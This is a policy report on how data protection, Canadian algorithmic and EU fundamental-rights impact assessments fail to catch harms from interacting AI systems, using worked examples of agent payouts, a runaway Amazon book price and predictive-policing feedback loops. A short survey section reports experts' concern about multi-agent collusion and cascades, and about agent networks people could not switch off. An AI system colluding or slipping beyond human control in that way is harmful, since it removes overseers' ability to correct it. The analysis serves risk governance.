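# Why impact assessments struggle with AI systems that interact

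## What an impact assessment does, and what changes when AI systems interact

An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out the harms a system may cause and the measures against them, usually before using the system. Several laws and government rules now require one for AI systems. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing of personal data. The EU AI Act provides for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) by some users of high-risk AI, and Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire for automated decision systems.

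The unit of assessment, or the thing being assessed, is usually one system run by one organisation. Some harms, however, appear only when several systems interact. For example, two sellers' pricing programs can drive a price to an absurd level even though each follows a sensible rule. The rest of this report covers whether assessments of single systems can catch such harms, and what might catch the ones they miss.

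### The steps of an assessment

Impact assessments differ in detail between regimes, but the order of work is much the same. For example, a retailer might want an AI agent to handle complaints. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. This one reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the complaint is fair and, if it is, credits the customer's account.

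The assessor begins by describing the system's purpose, the data it uses, the people it affects, and what it may do without a person's approval. The assessor then lists possible harms. The agent might reject a fair complaint, give worse service to customers who write poor English, reveal somebody's address, or pay out money it should not. The assessor scores each harm for likelihood and severity, often on scales from one to five, and multiplies the scores or looks up the result on a grid. Suppose wrongful payment gets a 4 for likelihood, because customers will try to claim money they are not owed, and a 3 for severity. The product is 12 out of a possible 25, which is high enough to require action, so the retailer forbids the agent to credit any customer more than 200 euros. This lowers severity to 1 and the product to 4, which the assessor records as the remaining risk. A manager then approves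 the system or sends it back. After that, somebody should review the document periodically and whenever the system changes.

This way of working came from environmental assessment, which the US National Environmental Policy Act has required of federal agencies since 1970. In 2021, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, compared the proposals for algorithms with older forms of impact assessment and found that the people involved construct the "impacts" in an assessment. Nobody observes an impact directly. The assessor picks a quantity, estimates its value with and without the project, and reports the difference. For a river, the quantity might be the level of a pollutant. The assessor does not measure the harms themselves, such as illness, crops that nobody can eat, and a stretch of water that people stop visiting.

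Tracing a pollutant to the harm it causes takes several specialists. Metcalf and colleagues describe a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows its effect on the body, and a developmental psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. They treat an impact as a stand-in for a harm, chosen because people can agree on it and act on it. It is not a fiction, but it can represent the harm poorly. They fear that organisations assessing AI will settle on measures that suit the organisation but are far removed from the harms people suffer.

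They also insist that an assessment achieves little unless it goes to a body with the power to demand changes. Often no separate body exists. Public agencies that write privacy impact assessments judge for themselves whether the result is adequate, and a company that commissions a human rights assessment decides which of its findings to act on. This is a weakness even when one company runs one system. If a harm arises from the interaction between two companies' systems, a company that judges its own assessment has no power to change the other company's system.

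### Five agents and one customer

Suppose the complaints agent does well and the retailer ends up with five of them, for deliveries, returns, billing, the loyalty scheme and the mobile app. Each may credit a customer up to 200 euros, and company policy caps the total per customer at 500 euros. The retailer tests each agent on thousands of complaints, and none pays more than 200 euros, so all five pass. Then a customer whose parcel came late, broken and wrongly billed writes to all five. Each approves the complaint and credits 200 euros. The customer receives 1,000 euros, twice what the policy allows, even though every agent kept to its own limit.

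If x₁ to x₅ are the five payments, the tests establish only that each is at most 200, and therefore that their sum is at most 1,000. The policy requires x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 500. With two agents the sum could not have passed 400, so testing them one at a time would have been enough. A third agent raises the possible total to 600, so an assessment that was correct for the first two becomes wrong even though neither agent has changed. A rule that requires a review when the assessed agent changes would not have required one here.

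Comparing the world with and without the system, as assessors do for a river, also goes wrong. Without the loyalty agent, the other four together can still pay 800 euros. The policy can therefore fail in both worlds, and an assessor may reasonably conclude that the loyalty agent is not to blame. The assessor could conclude the same about each of the other four. The retailer gets back under the cap only by withdrawing three agents.

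Overpayment of this kind is an interaction risk, meaning a risk that is absent, or much smaller, when each system runs alone and appears when they run together. The remedies apply to the group as a whole. The retailer could cut each agent's limit to 100 euros, which would keep the total to 500 or less, but a customer with a single fair claim for 200 would get only half of it. A shared record of payments could allow that customer to be paid in full while keeping the total within 500, provided the agents reserve money before they pay it. Without that step, the record creates a small interaction problem of its own. If it shows 300 euros paid and two agents read it at the same moment, each sees 200 left and pays 200, bringing the total to 700.

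### Behaviour that no part shows alone

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group of systems that no member shows alone. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal version. Write F for a test that a system either passes or fails, π for the joint behaviour of the group, and π₁ to πₙ for the behaviour of its members. Emergence is then the case where

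F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

with ∧ standing for "and". In words, the verdict on the whole differs from the verdict you would reach by checking every part and requiring them all to pass. If F is "pays no customer more than 500 euros", each of the five agents passes and the group fails.

Altmann and colleagues trace such effects mainly to how people build these systems. A designer must split the goal for the whole system into goals for separate agents, and part of the original goal is lost. Each agent then learns or computes behaviour that only roughly fits its own goal, which loses a little more. Better agents would reduce only the second loss. In the retailer's case, the lost part is the 500-euro cap, which appears in no single agent's instructions.

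Their experiments are deliberately simple. In one, two agents on a grid each have to get through the only door between two rooms. An agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target. The researchers worked out each agent's behaviour separately and then ran the two together, as might happen with products from different vendors. Both agents took the shortest route, reached the door at the same moment and blocked each other, so neither got through. In a second experiment, where the agents collected coins, one could end up following the other from coin to coin and picking up nothing. Both failures occurred with agents that planned their routes and with agents that learned by trial and error. The experiments don't measure how common such failures are in a warehouse, but they show that the failures can happen without a defect in either agent, or at least without one that a solo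 test would reveal.

The formula covers groups that fail even though every member passes, and also groups that pass even though a member fails. If a retailer will accept wrongful credits on at most 1% of complaints, and its agent issues them on 5%, the agent fails on its own. If a second agent checks the credits and stops nine out of ten wrongful ones, the rate falls to 0.5% and the pair passes. An assessor who rejected every part that failed its own test would have rejected this acceptable arrangement. The result depends on how the retailer measured the nine-out-of-ten rate. If it used another system's mistakes, and both of its own agents run on the same underlying model, the second agent may miss exactly the mistakes that the first one makes.

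In the 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed the notion of weak emergence, which helps distinguish behaviours by how hard they are to predict. A behaviour of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and their starting conditions, but one can derive it only by simulating the parts together, step by step.

The usual illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off. The rules are quick to learn, but people found out what one five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, does by running it. It grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into still shapes, blinking shapes and a few that move away forever.

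Even if an assessor had perfect documentation of every agent, some of the group's behaviour would remain unknown until somebody ran the agents together or ran a good enough model of them. Studying each agent separately, however thoroughly, cannot reveal that behaviour.

Anyone with a list of the five agents and their limits could work out the 1,000-euro payout by adding up the limits, so it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. But the billing agent's assessor has neither that list nor any reason to ask for it. Adding up limits would not show how much the retailer will lose in a year, because that depends on how many customers discover the trick and tell others, whether the retailer's fraud filter then tightens, and which agent people turn to once it does. A wider unit of assessment would deal with the missing list, while the yearly loss calls for simulation, or for a cautious start and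 close monitoring.

### Forms of interaction risk, and how experts rate them

Three forms come up repeatedly in the cases ahead, though they are not the only ones. Collusion is behaviour by which competitors keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input, through other systems or through the world, so a small error can grow with each round. A cascade is a series of failures across systems, each causing the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers cascades and five other failure modes in groups of agents built on large language models, including communication breakdowns between agents and the "monoculture collapse" that can follow when many agents share a model.

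Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much these risks matter compared with the other dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

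One of the 24 risks was "multi-agent risks", which the study defined broadly to include conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. It was not among the five most severe, which dangerous capabilities and competition between developers led. The experts also rated the risks in a scenario where governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, only five risks had a chance of catastrophe above 10%, and none had a chance below 5%. Multi-agent risks were not among the five, so the experts' average for them lies between 5% and 10%, which is high for a risk in the middle of the list.

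This result should be discounted somewhat. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 of the 272 rated this one. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than experienced forecasters do.

There is also reason to think the ranking is too low. One participant described multi-agent systems as mainly a catalyst for other risks. If a group of agents carries out a cyberattack that no single agent could manage, an expert may count the harm under cyberattacks rather than under multi-agent systems. The researchers acknowledge that their categories overlap and that the survey forced separate labels on them. Rating 24 risks one at a time can miss how they interact, which is a smaller version of the problem with assessing five agents one at a time.

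Other participants also raised the lack of an overview. One imagined 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, and asked who would be able to audit them. Another expected millions of agents to produce behaviour that nobody intended, in a system people would by then depend on too heavily to switch off. The panel gave primary responsibility for addressing nearly all the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A retailer that rents a model and fills in a form about its complaints agent does not belong to either group.

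## What the official forms ask

The official forms, most of which are public, partly assume one bounded system. The European and Canadian forms leave room to write about other systems, and a few provisions of EU law explicitly mention interaction. However, very little in them would lead an assessor to a harm that depends on somebody else's system. The clearest duties to look for such harms also fall on the company that makes an AI system, while the organisation that uses it is responsible for the impact assessment.

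### The European data protection template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a model form for DPIAs on 10 March 2026, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). An accompanying *Explainer* (2026) goes through it field by field. The EDPB noted in its April announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), that organisations don't have to use the form and may follow any method they like. The EDPB took comments on this draft until 9 June 2026 and planned to finalise it afterwards. National authorities would then either adopt it as their only template or make their own forms compatible with it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

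The form covers a "processing", meaning something an organisation does with personal data for a purpose, such as handling complaints. A processing need not be a single AI system, so the retailer with five agents could describe all five in one DPIA or write five. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and it must carry out the DPIA. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a processor, and the host's suppliers are sub-processors. The form has tables for controllers, processors and sub-processors.

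Overpaying a customer is the retailer's loss and hardly a data protection matter, but in a variant of the example the customer loses. The five agents share a customer record. After a customer sends back three items in a month, the returns agent writes "possible abuse" on the record. Because of that note, the billing agent doubts the customer's next complaint and adds a note of its own. The returns agent then finds two notes and refuses any further returns, counting the second note as new evidence even though it was based on the first.

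In one field of the form, the assessor records what the DPIA covers, what it leaves out, and why, so a regulator can question that boundary. But the retailer can write "the returns agent only; the other four have their own DPIAs". Although this answer is true and gives a reason, all five DPIAs could still leave out the exchange of notes.

The assessor then divides the processing into phases, labels the operations in each as collection, use, storage, sharing or deletion, and describes the full chain of controller, processors and sub-processors. The form also calls for a list of important assets, which may include models, APIs (connections that let programs call one another) and interfaces that pass data to third parties. An assessor who does this carefully will find many links between systems. If all five agents are in scope, the data-flow diagram that the form recommends would show the notes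 going round in a circle. The same diagram for the returns agent alone would show notes coming in from the customer record and going back out to it, which would not look unusual.

Contracts determine which companies belong to the chain of processors. A cloud host belongs because it works for the retailer. Another shop that reads the same fraud database does so for its own purposes, so it would appear at most as a recipient of data, and that shop's own DPIA would cover what its systems do with a note. A system that receives no personal data from the retailer, and affects it only through prices or stock levels, would probably not appear at all.

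Interaction risks fit best in a table of harms that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", a phrase from the EDPB's explainer. Malfunctions, mistakes and attacks go in a separate table. This addresses a common complaint that risk forms lead assessors to look only for faults. The refusal of returns belongs in the first table, since each agent followed its rules, but the assessor has to think of it unaided. The explainer's examples of causes, such as unique identifiers and long retention periods, are features of the processing being assessed, and the form has no field for other automated systems that act on the same people.

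Scoring can hide the problem further. The usual formula in the explainer is risk = likelihood × severity, which the assessor applies to one scenario at a time. Suppose the returns agent puts a wrongful note on 2% of customers, and the billing agent, tested alone on clean records, also does so on 2%. If the two errors were independent, the share of customers with two wrongful notes would be

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

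or 4 in 10,000. Now suppose the billing agent adds a note to half of the records on which it finds one. The share becomes at least

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

or 100 in 10,000, which is 25 times as many. A row for each agent's errors would show 2%, and both rows would be correct. The harm gets its proper likelihood only if somebody adds a third row for the two agents together and measures how often one follows the other.

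The form allows the assessor to adjust scores for aggravating factors, such as a very large number of affected people or people who depend on the organisation. The EDPB also notes that a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. Both help the assessor account for a rare and destructive cascade, provided it is on the list of risks.

### The Canadian score

The Canadian questionnaire covers automated systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Its score determines which safeguards a federal department must adopt. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated 28 May 2026, sets out the points as follows.

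| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk questions give the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). Higher levels have stricter requirements for things like peer review and human involvement in decisions.

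Take a system with 80 raw points and 65 mitigation points. Without any deduction it would stand at

80 / 169 = 47.3%

which is Level II. The department has earned 65 / 77 = 84.4% of the mitigation points, so it qualifies for the deduction:

80 × 0.85 = 68, and 68 / 169 = 40.2%

The system is still at Level II. The deduction changes the level only for systems near a boundary. For example, a system with 90 raw points would fall from 53.3% (Level III) to 45.3% (Level II). The deduction is all or nothing and requires at least 62 mitigation points.

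Now suppose the department has a second system with the same scores. The first system ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to contain an error. The second assigns officers to check the highest-ranked claims, and their findings go back to the first as new data. The department would have two results of 40.2%, and the scoring rules contain no step that combines them. If it pooled the points, it would get (68 + 68) / (169 + 169), which is again 40.2%. Taking the average or the higher of the two gives the same figure.

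A better scoring formula would not help much, because each score is based on facts about one system. Two systems that run separately can have almost the same scores as two that feed into each other in a loop. A department has to enter information about the loop before scoring starts. It could do this by treating both systems as one and filling in a single questionnaire, but only if it already suspects that the connection matters.

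Some of the individual questions do touch on connections. Completed questionnaires that departments have published include one on whether the system will interface with other IT systems and another on whether it will use data from several sources. A yes adds points. This helps a little, because someone has to find out whether a connection exists. But a link to an archive counts as much as a link to another decision system, and the answer doesn't show whether the system's output ever returns to it as input. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so a department that put a joint limit on its two systems would have no obvious place to claim credit for it.

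When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Government of Canada instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a system with a true raw score of 88 (52.1%) and no deduction belongs at Level III. If the department doesn't know the answers to two risk questions worth four points each, the score falls to 80 (47.3%) and the system drops to Level II. Such gaps are likely in questions about interaction, because another department or a supplier often has the answers.

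Other parts of the procedure partly make up for the questionnaire's weaknesses. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before it puts the system into production, when it should know more. It must publish the final result, so outsiders can compare two departments' answers, which is not generally possible with DPIAs. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The scheduled review matters for interaction because a new neighbouring system changes neither, and so would not trigger a review by itself. The guide suggests more frequent reviews where the system's environment changes rapidly, although the department chooses the interval.

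### Fundamental rights assessments and the ISO standard

The FRIA is newer, and nobody has to carry one out yet. Article 27 of the EU AI Act puts the duty on certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system). As adopted in 2024, the article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It applies only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and it exempts critical infrastructure such as power and road traffic. The retailer with its complaints agents would not have to carry out a FRIA.

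A deployer must describe the processes in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. The word "processes" is fairly broad, so if a city uses one AI system to rank applicants for housing and another to detect fraud among them, an honest description of the process would include both. But the deployer only has to list the risks of using the high-risk system being assessed, and it could do that without asking what happens when one system acts on the other's output.

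The European Commission published a draft form for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the form's questions follow the structure of Article 27 of the AI Act, and comments are open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to complete the assessment before they start using a system, update it if they consider that any of the required information has changed, and report the result to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. An authority that receives FRIAs from many deployers could notice that ten deployers rely on the same model, or that one deployer's output is another's input, but the Act does not specifically require it to look for these connections.

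These duties begin on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. The reasons in its preamble include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance. For high-risk AI built into products covered by certain EU product-safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

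In the meantime, organisations can use ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard on "AI system impact assessment". It offers guidance on when to assess a system, whom to involve, and how to record likely effects on individuals, groups and society. The record includes the environment in which the organisation will use the system, which is a natural place to mention other systems nearby. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding. As the title suggests, each assessment normally covers one AI system, and an organisation can carry it out before release and again during use.

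### Legal provisions that look beyond one system

The criticism that impact assessments ignore interaction between AI systems is mostly right about the official forms, but several provisions of the GDPR and the AI Act go further. These provisions differ in who has to act and when.

| Provision | Who acts | When | Matter covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Recital 92 | Controllers, if they choose | Before use | One DPIA for more than one project |
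| GDPR, Article 35(11) | Controller | During use | Review when the risk changes |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Provider of a high-risk system | In design, before release | Resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Before release, with later updates | Description of how the system interacts with other hardware and software, including AI |
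| AI Act, Article 72(2) | Provider of a high-risk system | After release | Analysis of interaction with other AI systems, where relevant |

Recital 92 of the GDPR is the strongest evidence that a DPIA can cover more than one project. It says a broader subject may be "reasonable and economical", for example when public authorities plan a common application or platform, or when several controllers plan to introduce one across an industry. Five hospitals that buy the same system for ranking emergency patients could therefore assess it together, and might notice that a patient whose ambulance is turned away by one hospital would be ranked the same way at the next.

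A recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty by itself, so the hospitals could also lawfully write five separate DPIAs. The examples also concern organisations that knowingly share something. Two companies whose separate systems affect each other through their customers have no common platform to assess, and may not know about each other. The recital doesn't prevent them from cooperating, but a joint DPIA would save them little when their systems differ.

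Article 35(11) requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether it is still handling data in line with its DPIA, at least when the risk from the processing changes. The retailer therefore ought to look again when it adds a third agent, even though the first two stay the same. The EDPB's template likewise lists a change in the "organisational or societal context" as one reason for carrying out a DPIA, even if the processing itself stays the same.

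The change can be hard to notice. The retailer can learn about its own new agent if the people who installed it tell the people who wrote the earlier DPIAs. It has no comparable way to learn that a delivery company has started using its late-delivery notices to train a fraud detector, and Article 35(11) does not require the delivery company to tell the retailer.

The AI Act is more explicit about interaction, and it places the duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, in particular those due to interaction with people or "other systems". It also explicitly covers feedback loops, requiring providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs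 influence later inputs.

Resilience to errors is a property of one system, and a provider can test it by sending the system bad inputs and checking that it copes. But in the example of the shared customer record, each agent receives a properly formatted note from a trusted source, so there may be no error for it to resist. The rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning, though two systems with fixed rules can also form a loop by responding to each other's latest output.

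Under Annex IV, a provider's technical documentation must describe how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, "including with other AI systems". The provider therefore has to record the connections, which is the information that was missing in the case of the five agents. However, a provider can describe only the connections it knows about or can foresee. A company that sells a system for ranking job applicants knows which file formats and APIs it supports, but it probably doesn't know that one customer has connected it to a chatbot that interviews the applicants.

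Article 72(2) could fill that gap because it applies while the system is in use. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, and "where relevant" they must also analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. Of these provisions, it comes closest to requiring a study of interaction risk. The data can come from deployers or other sources. If a deployer reports that its applicant-ranking system began to favour odd answers after the chatbot arrived, the provider has a clear reason to investigate.

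The duty's effect will depend on the words "where relevant". The provider initially decides whether interaction is relevant, perhaps before it has the data to tell. It can ask its own customers for information, but the article gives it no right to demand logs from the maker of the chatbot. If both products are high-risk, both providers must analyse the interaction, but each may have only the records from its own product.

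These AI Act duties cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply to the retailer's agents or most programs that set prices. They also have no practical effect yet, because the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk requirements that the documentation and monitoring are meant to support. The Act's transitional rules generally exempt systems already on the market at the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A new system starting to operate alongside an existing one would not count as a change in the existing system's design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

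When completing the FRIA, the deployer must take account of the information that the provider supplies with the system, which may include warnings about known interactions. Information can also flow back to the provider through its monitoring. Both routes connect a provider with its own customers, but the harder cases involve two providers, or two deployers, with no contract between them.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives very large online platforms a wider duty to assess systemic risks. A platform that finds such risks will probably need a DPIA too, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

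### Who is responsible for an agent

All these rules assume that someone can identify the controller, processor, provider and deployer, which is harder with agents. In January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*. Its list of new risks includes the division of responsibility between controllers and processors along an agent's supply chain. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that this applies particularly where agents from several vendors work together.

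The ICO says organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. It also found that design choices, such as which databases and tools an agent can reach, affect how the law applies. An agent that can read only the current order poses a smaller problem than one with access to every customer's history, and an organisation can decide what its agent can access before it knows much about other companies' agents.

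The report is a regulator's early assessment, not formal guidance, as A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out. Its summary lists eight new risks, including overly broad purposes, excessive use of personal data and new security threats, but none is specifically about harm from independent agents that act on one another. The closest is uncertainty over roles, which matters in practice because only a controller must carry out a DPIA.

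Suppose a customer of the retailer uses another company's shopping assistant to write complaints. The assistant's maker may be a controller if it decides how the assistant uses the customer's order history. But it may argue that the customer decides this and that the maker is only a processor. European data protection law does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so if that argument succeeds, perhaps no one has to do a DPIA for the assistant. The retailer still has to do one for its complaints agents if the risk to customers is high.

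Even if both companies accept that they are controllers and write careful DPIAs, the exchange between the agents can cause a harm that neither document covers. The assistant might learn which wording gets complaints approved. The retailer's agent might respond to a surge of such complaints by demanding more evidence from everybody. Customers who have never used the assistant would then find it harder to get their money back. They are the retailer's customers, so the risk belongs in the retailer's DPIA. To estimate it, the retailer would need to know how many customers use such assistants and how quickly the assistants adapt. The assistants' makers have that information, but no provision described here requires them to share it with the retailer.

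## Feedback loops: a runaway book price and a policing model

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each asked more than $1 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen traced the prices to a feedback loop between two pricing programs. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

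Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book from profnath to fill the order, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

### When a loop grows and when it settles

The figures hold up. The two copies first cost 1,730,045.91 and 2,198,177.95 dollars, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, and the second price divided by the first is 1.270589. Let P be bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Profnath moves to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then moves to

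1.270589 × 0.9983 × P = 1.2684 × P

so each round adds 26.8%. Two rounds from 2,198,177.95 dollars lead to about 3,536,675 dollars, and Eisen saw 3,536,675.57 on the second day.

The price peaked at 23,698,655.93 dollars on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to 106.23 dollars and bordeebook followed with 134.97, which gives some idea of an ordinary price for a new copy. From 134.97 dollars to the peak is a rise of about 175,600 times. The number of rounds, n, that this takes is

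n = ln(175,600) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 50.8

so 51 rounds are enough, or about seven weeks at one round a day. Even from 35.54 dollars it would take only 57. The cut didn't end the loop either. By 23 April the price had climbed back to 237.19 dollars, as Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reported. No whole number of rounds at the old factors gives that figure, so one of the sellers may have adjusted something, but not enough to stop the climb.

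The general rule is short. If one seller multiplies the other's price by a, and the other multiplies by b, each round multiplies the price by ab. The price grows without limit if ab is greater than 1 and shrinks if ab is less than 1. Pure multiplication would shrink it towards zero, but pricing programs often include a fixed amount as well, such as a handling charge. If a round takes the price from P to abP + c, the price stops moving where P = abP + c, which is at

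P = c / (1 − ab)

With ab = 0.95 and c = 5 dollars, the price settles at 100 dollars wherever it starts, because each round removes 5% of the remaining gap.

Neither factor reveals the outcome by itself:

| One seller's factor | The other's factor | Product | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.2684 | Rises 26.8% |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.9966 | Falls 0.3% |
| 0.78 | 1.270589 | 0.9911 | Falls 0.9% |

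Against a copy of itself, profnath's program would slowly cut the price, but against any rival that set its price more than 0.17% above profnath's, it would push the price up. Bordeebook's markup would not have driven prices up against a rival that undercut it by 22%. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem. With the rival's price held at 40 dollars, profnath's program would have set a price of 39.93 dollars and bordeebook's 50.82, and both prices would have stayed there.

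Under today's rules, neither seller would have to write an impact assessment. The programs processed no personal data, were not run for a Canadian department, and did nothing that the AI Act treats as high-risk. If bordeebook had assessed its program, it would have needed to know profnath's pricing rule, which profnath could change at any time. Eisen worked out both rules from public prices, but only after the programs had raised the price above a million dollars. Programs that learn how to set prices may not use a fixed factor that an observer could work out.

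Preventing the harm would have taken much less knowledge than predicting it. Eisen noted that neither program had a built-in sanity check. If bordeebook had capped its price at 200 dollars, profnath's price would have stopped at 199.66 dollars. Bordeebook could have set that cap without knowing how profnath set its price.

### A loop that runs through police patrols

The second loop can arise in place-based predictive policing, where a program uses records of past crime to mark the places officers should patrol. If the crimes those officers discover are added to the records, the program's next predictions depend partly on where it sent officers before. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

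In a simple model of policing, a town has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning somebody draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

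Suppose first that the districts have the same amount of crime. The long-run split of patrols is then random, when it should be even. It follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, district A ends up with 60% of the patrols on average. The officer gathers no evidence about the district he isn't in, so nothing corrects the starting imbalance.

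Now suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. Instead, Ensign and colleagues prove, B's share tends to 100%. To see why, let r be the number of black balls for each red one. The odds that the next new ball is black rather than red are

r × 0.11 / 0.10 = 1.1 × r

The additions therefore favour B more strongly than the existing balls do, and r keeps rising on average.

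The theorem gives the end point but not the speed, and with rates this close the drift is extremely slow. On an average path, r doubles only after the number of records in A has grown by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰). A police force would replace its software long before that, so for two such similar districts the more practical worry is the initial imbalance in the records.

The feedback loop runs faster when the gap between districts is larger or the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, starting with 609 and 379 balls. They estimated true drug use at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day and removed 1% of the balls each day. By those estimates, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

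Most police records also include crimes that residents report, and patrols don't necessarily affect those reports. When the researchers gave equal weight to reported crimes and crimes discovered by officers, the error shrank. Their formula puts the first Oakland district at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This result depends on the generous assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

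### The proposed correction

The correction is to discard discoveries more often in places that officers visit more often. After a discovery, somebody draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. Say the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, and crime is equally common in both, with a chance λ of discovery per visit. The chances of adding a ball on a given day are then

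A: 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ

B: 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ

The two are equal, as they should be. If B has 10% more crime, it gains 10% more balls, and the mix of balls in the urn settles at a proportion that matches the crime rates.

A police force could apply this correction without access to the program's internals, since it changes only which records go in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used commercial product, in 300 one-year simulations. The predicted rates swung wildly from run to run without the correction and varied around the right ratio with it, though still with a lot of noise. One drawback is that the rule discards 82% of discoveries at a 90–10 split when crime is equal.

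The correction also can't fix records that were skewed in the first place. If officers record every offence in A but only half of those in B, the corrected urn will settle on twice as many patrols in A as in B, even if crime is equal. The researchers acknowledge that their remedy may fail when discoveries don't reflect actual crime.

### What studies of deployed systems found

The loop can run away only if officers follow the predictions, their presence leads to more records, and those records go back into the program. In practice, all of these links can be weak.

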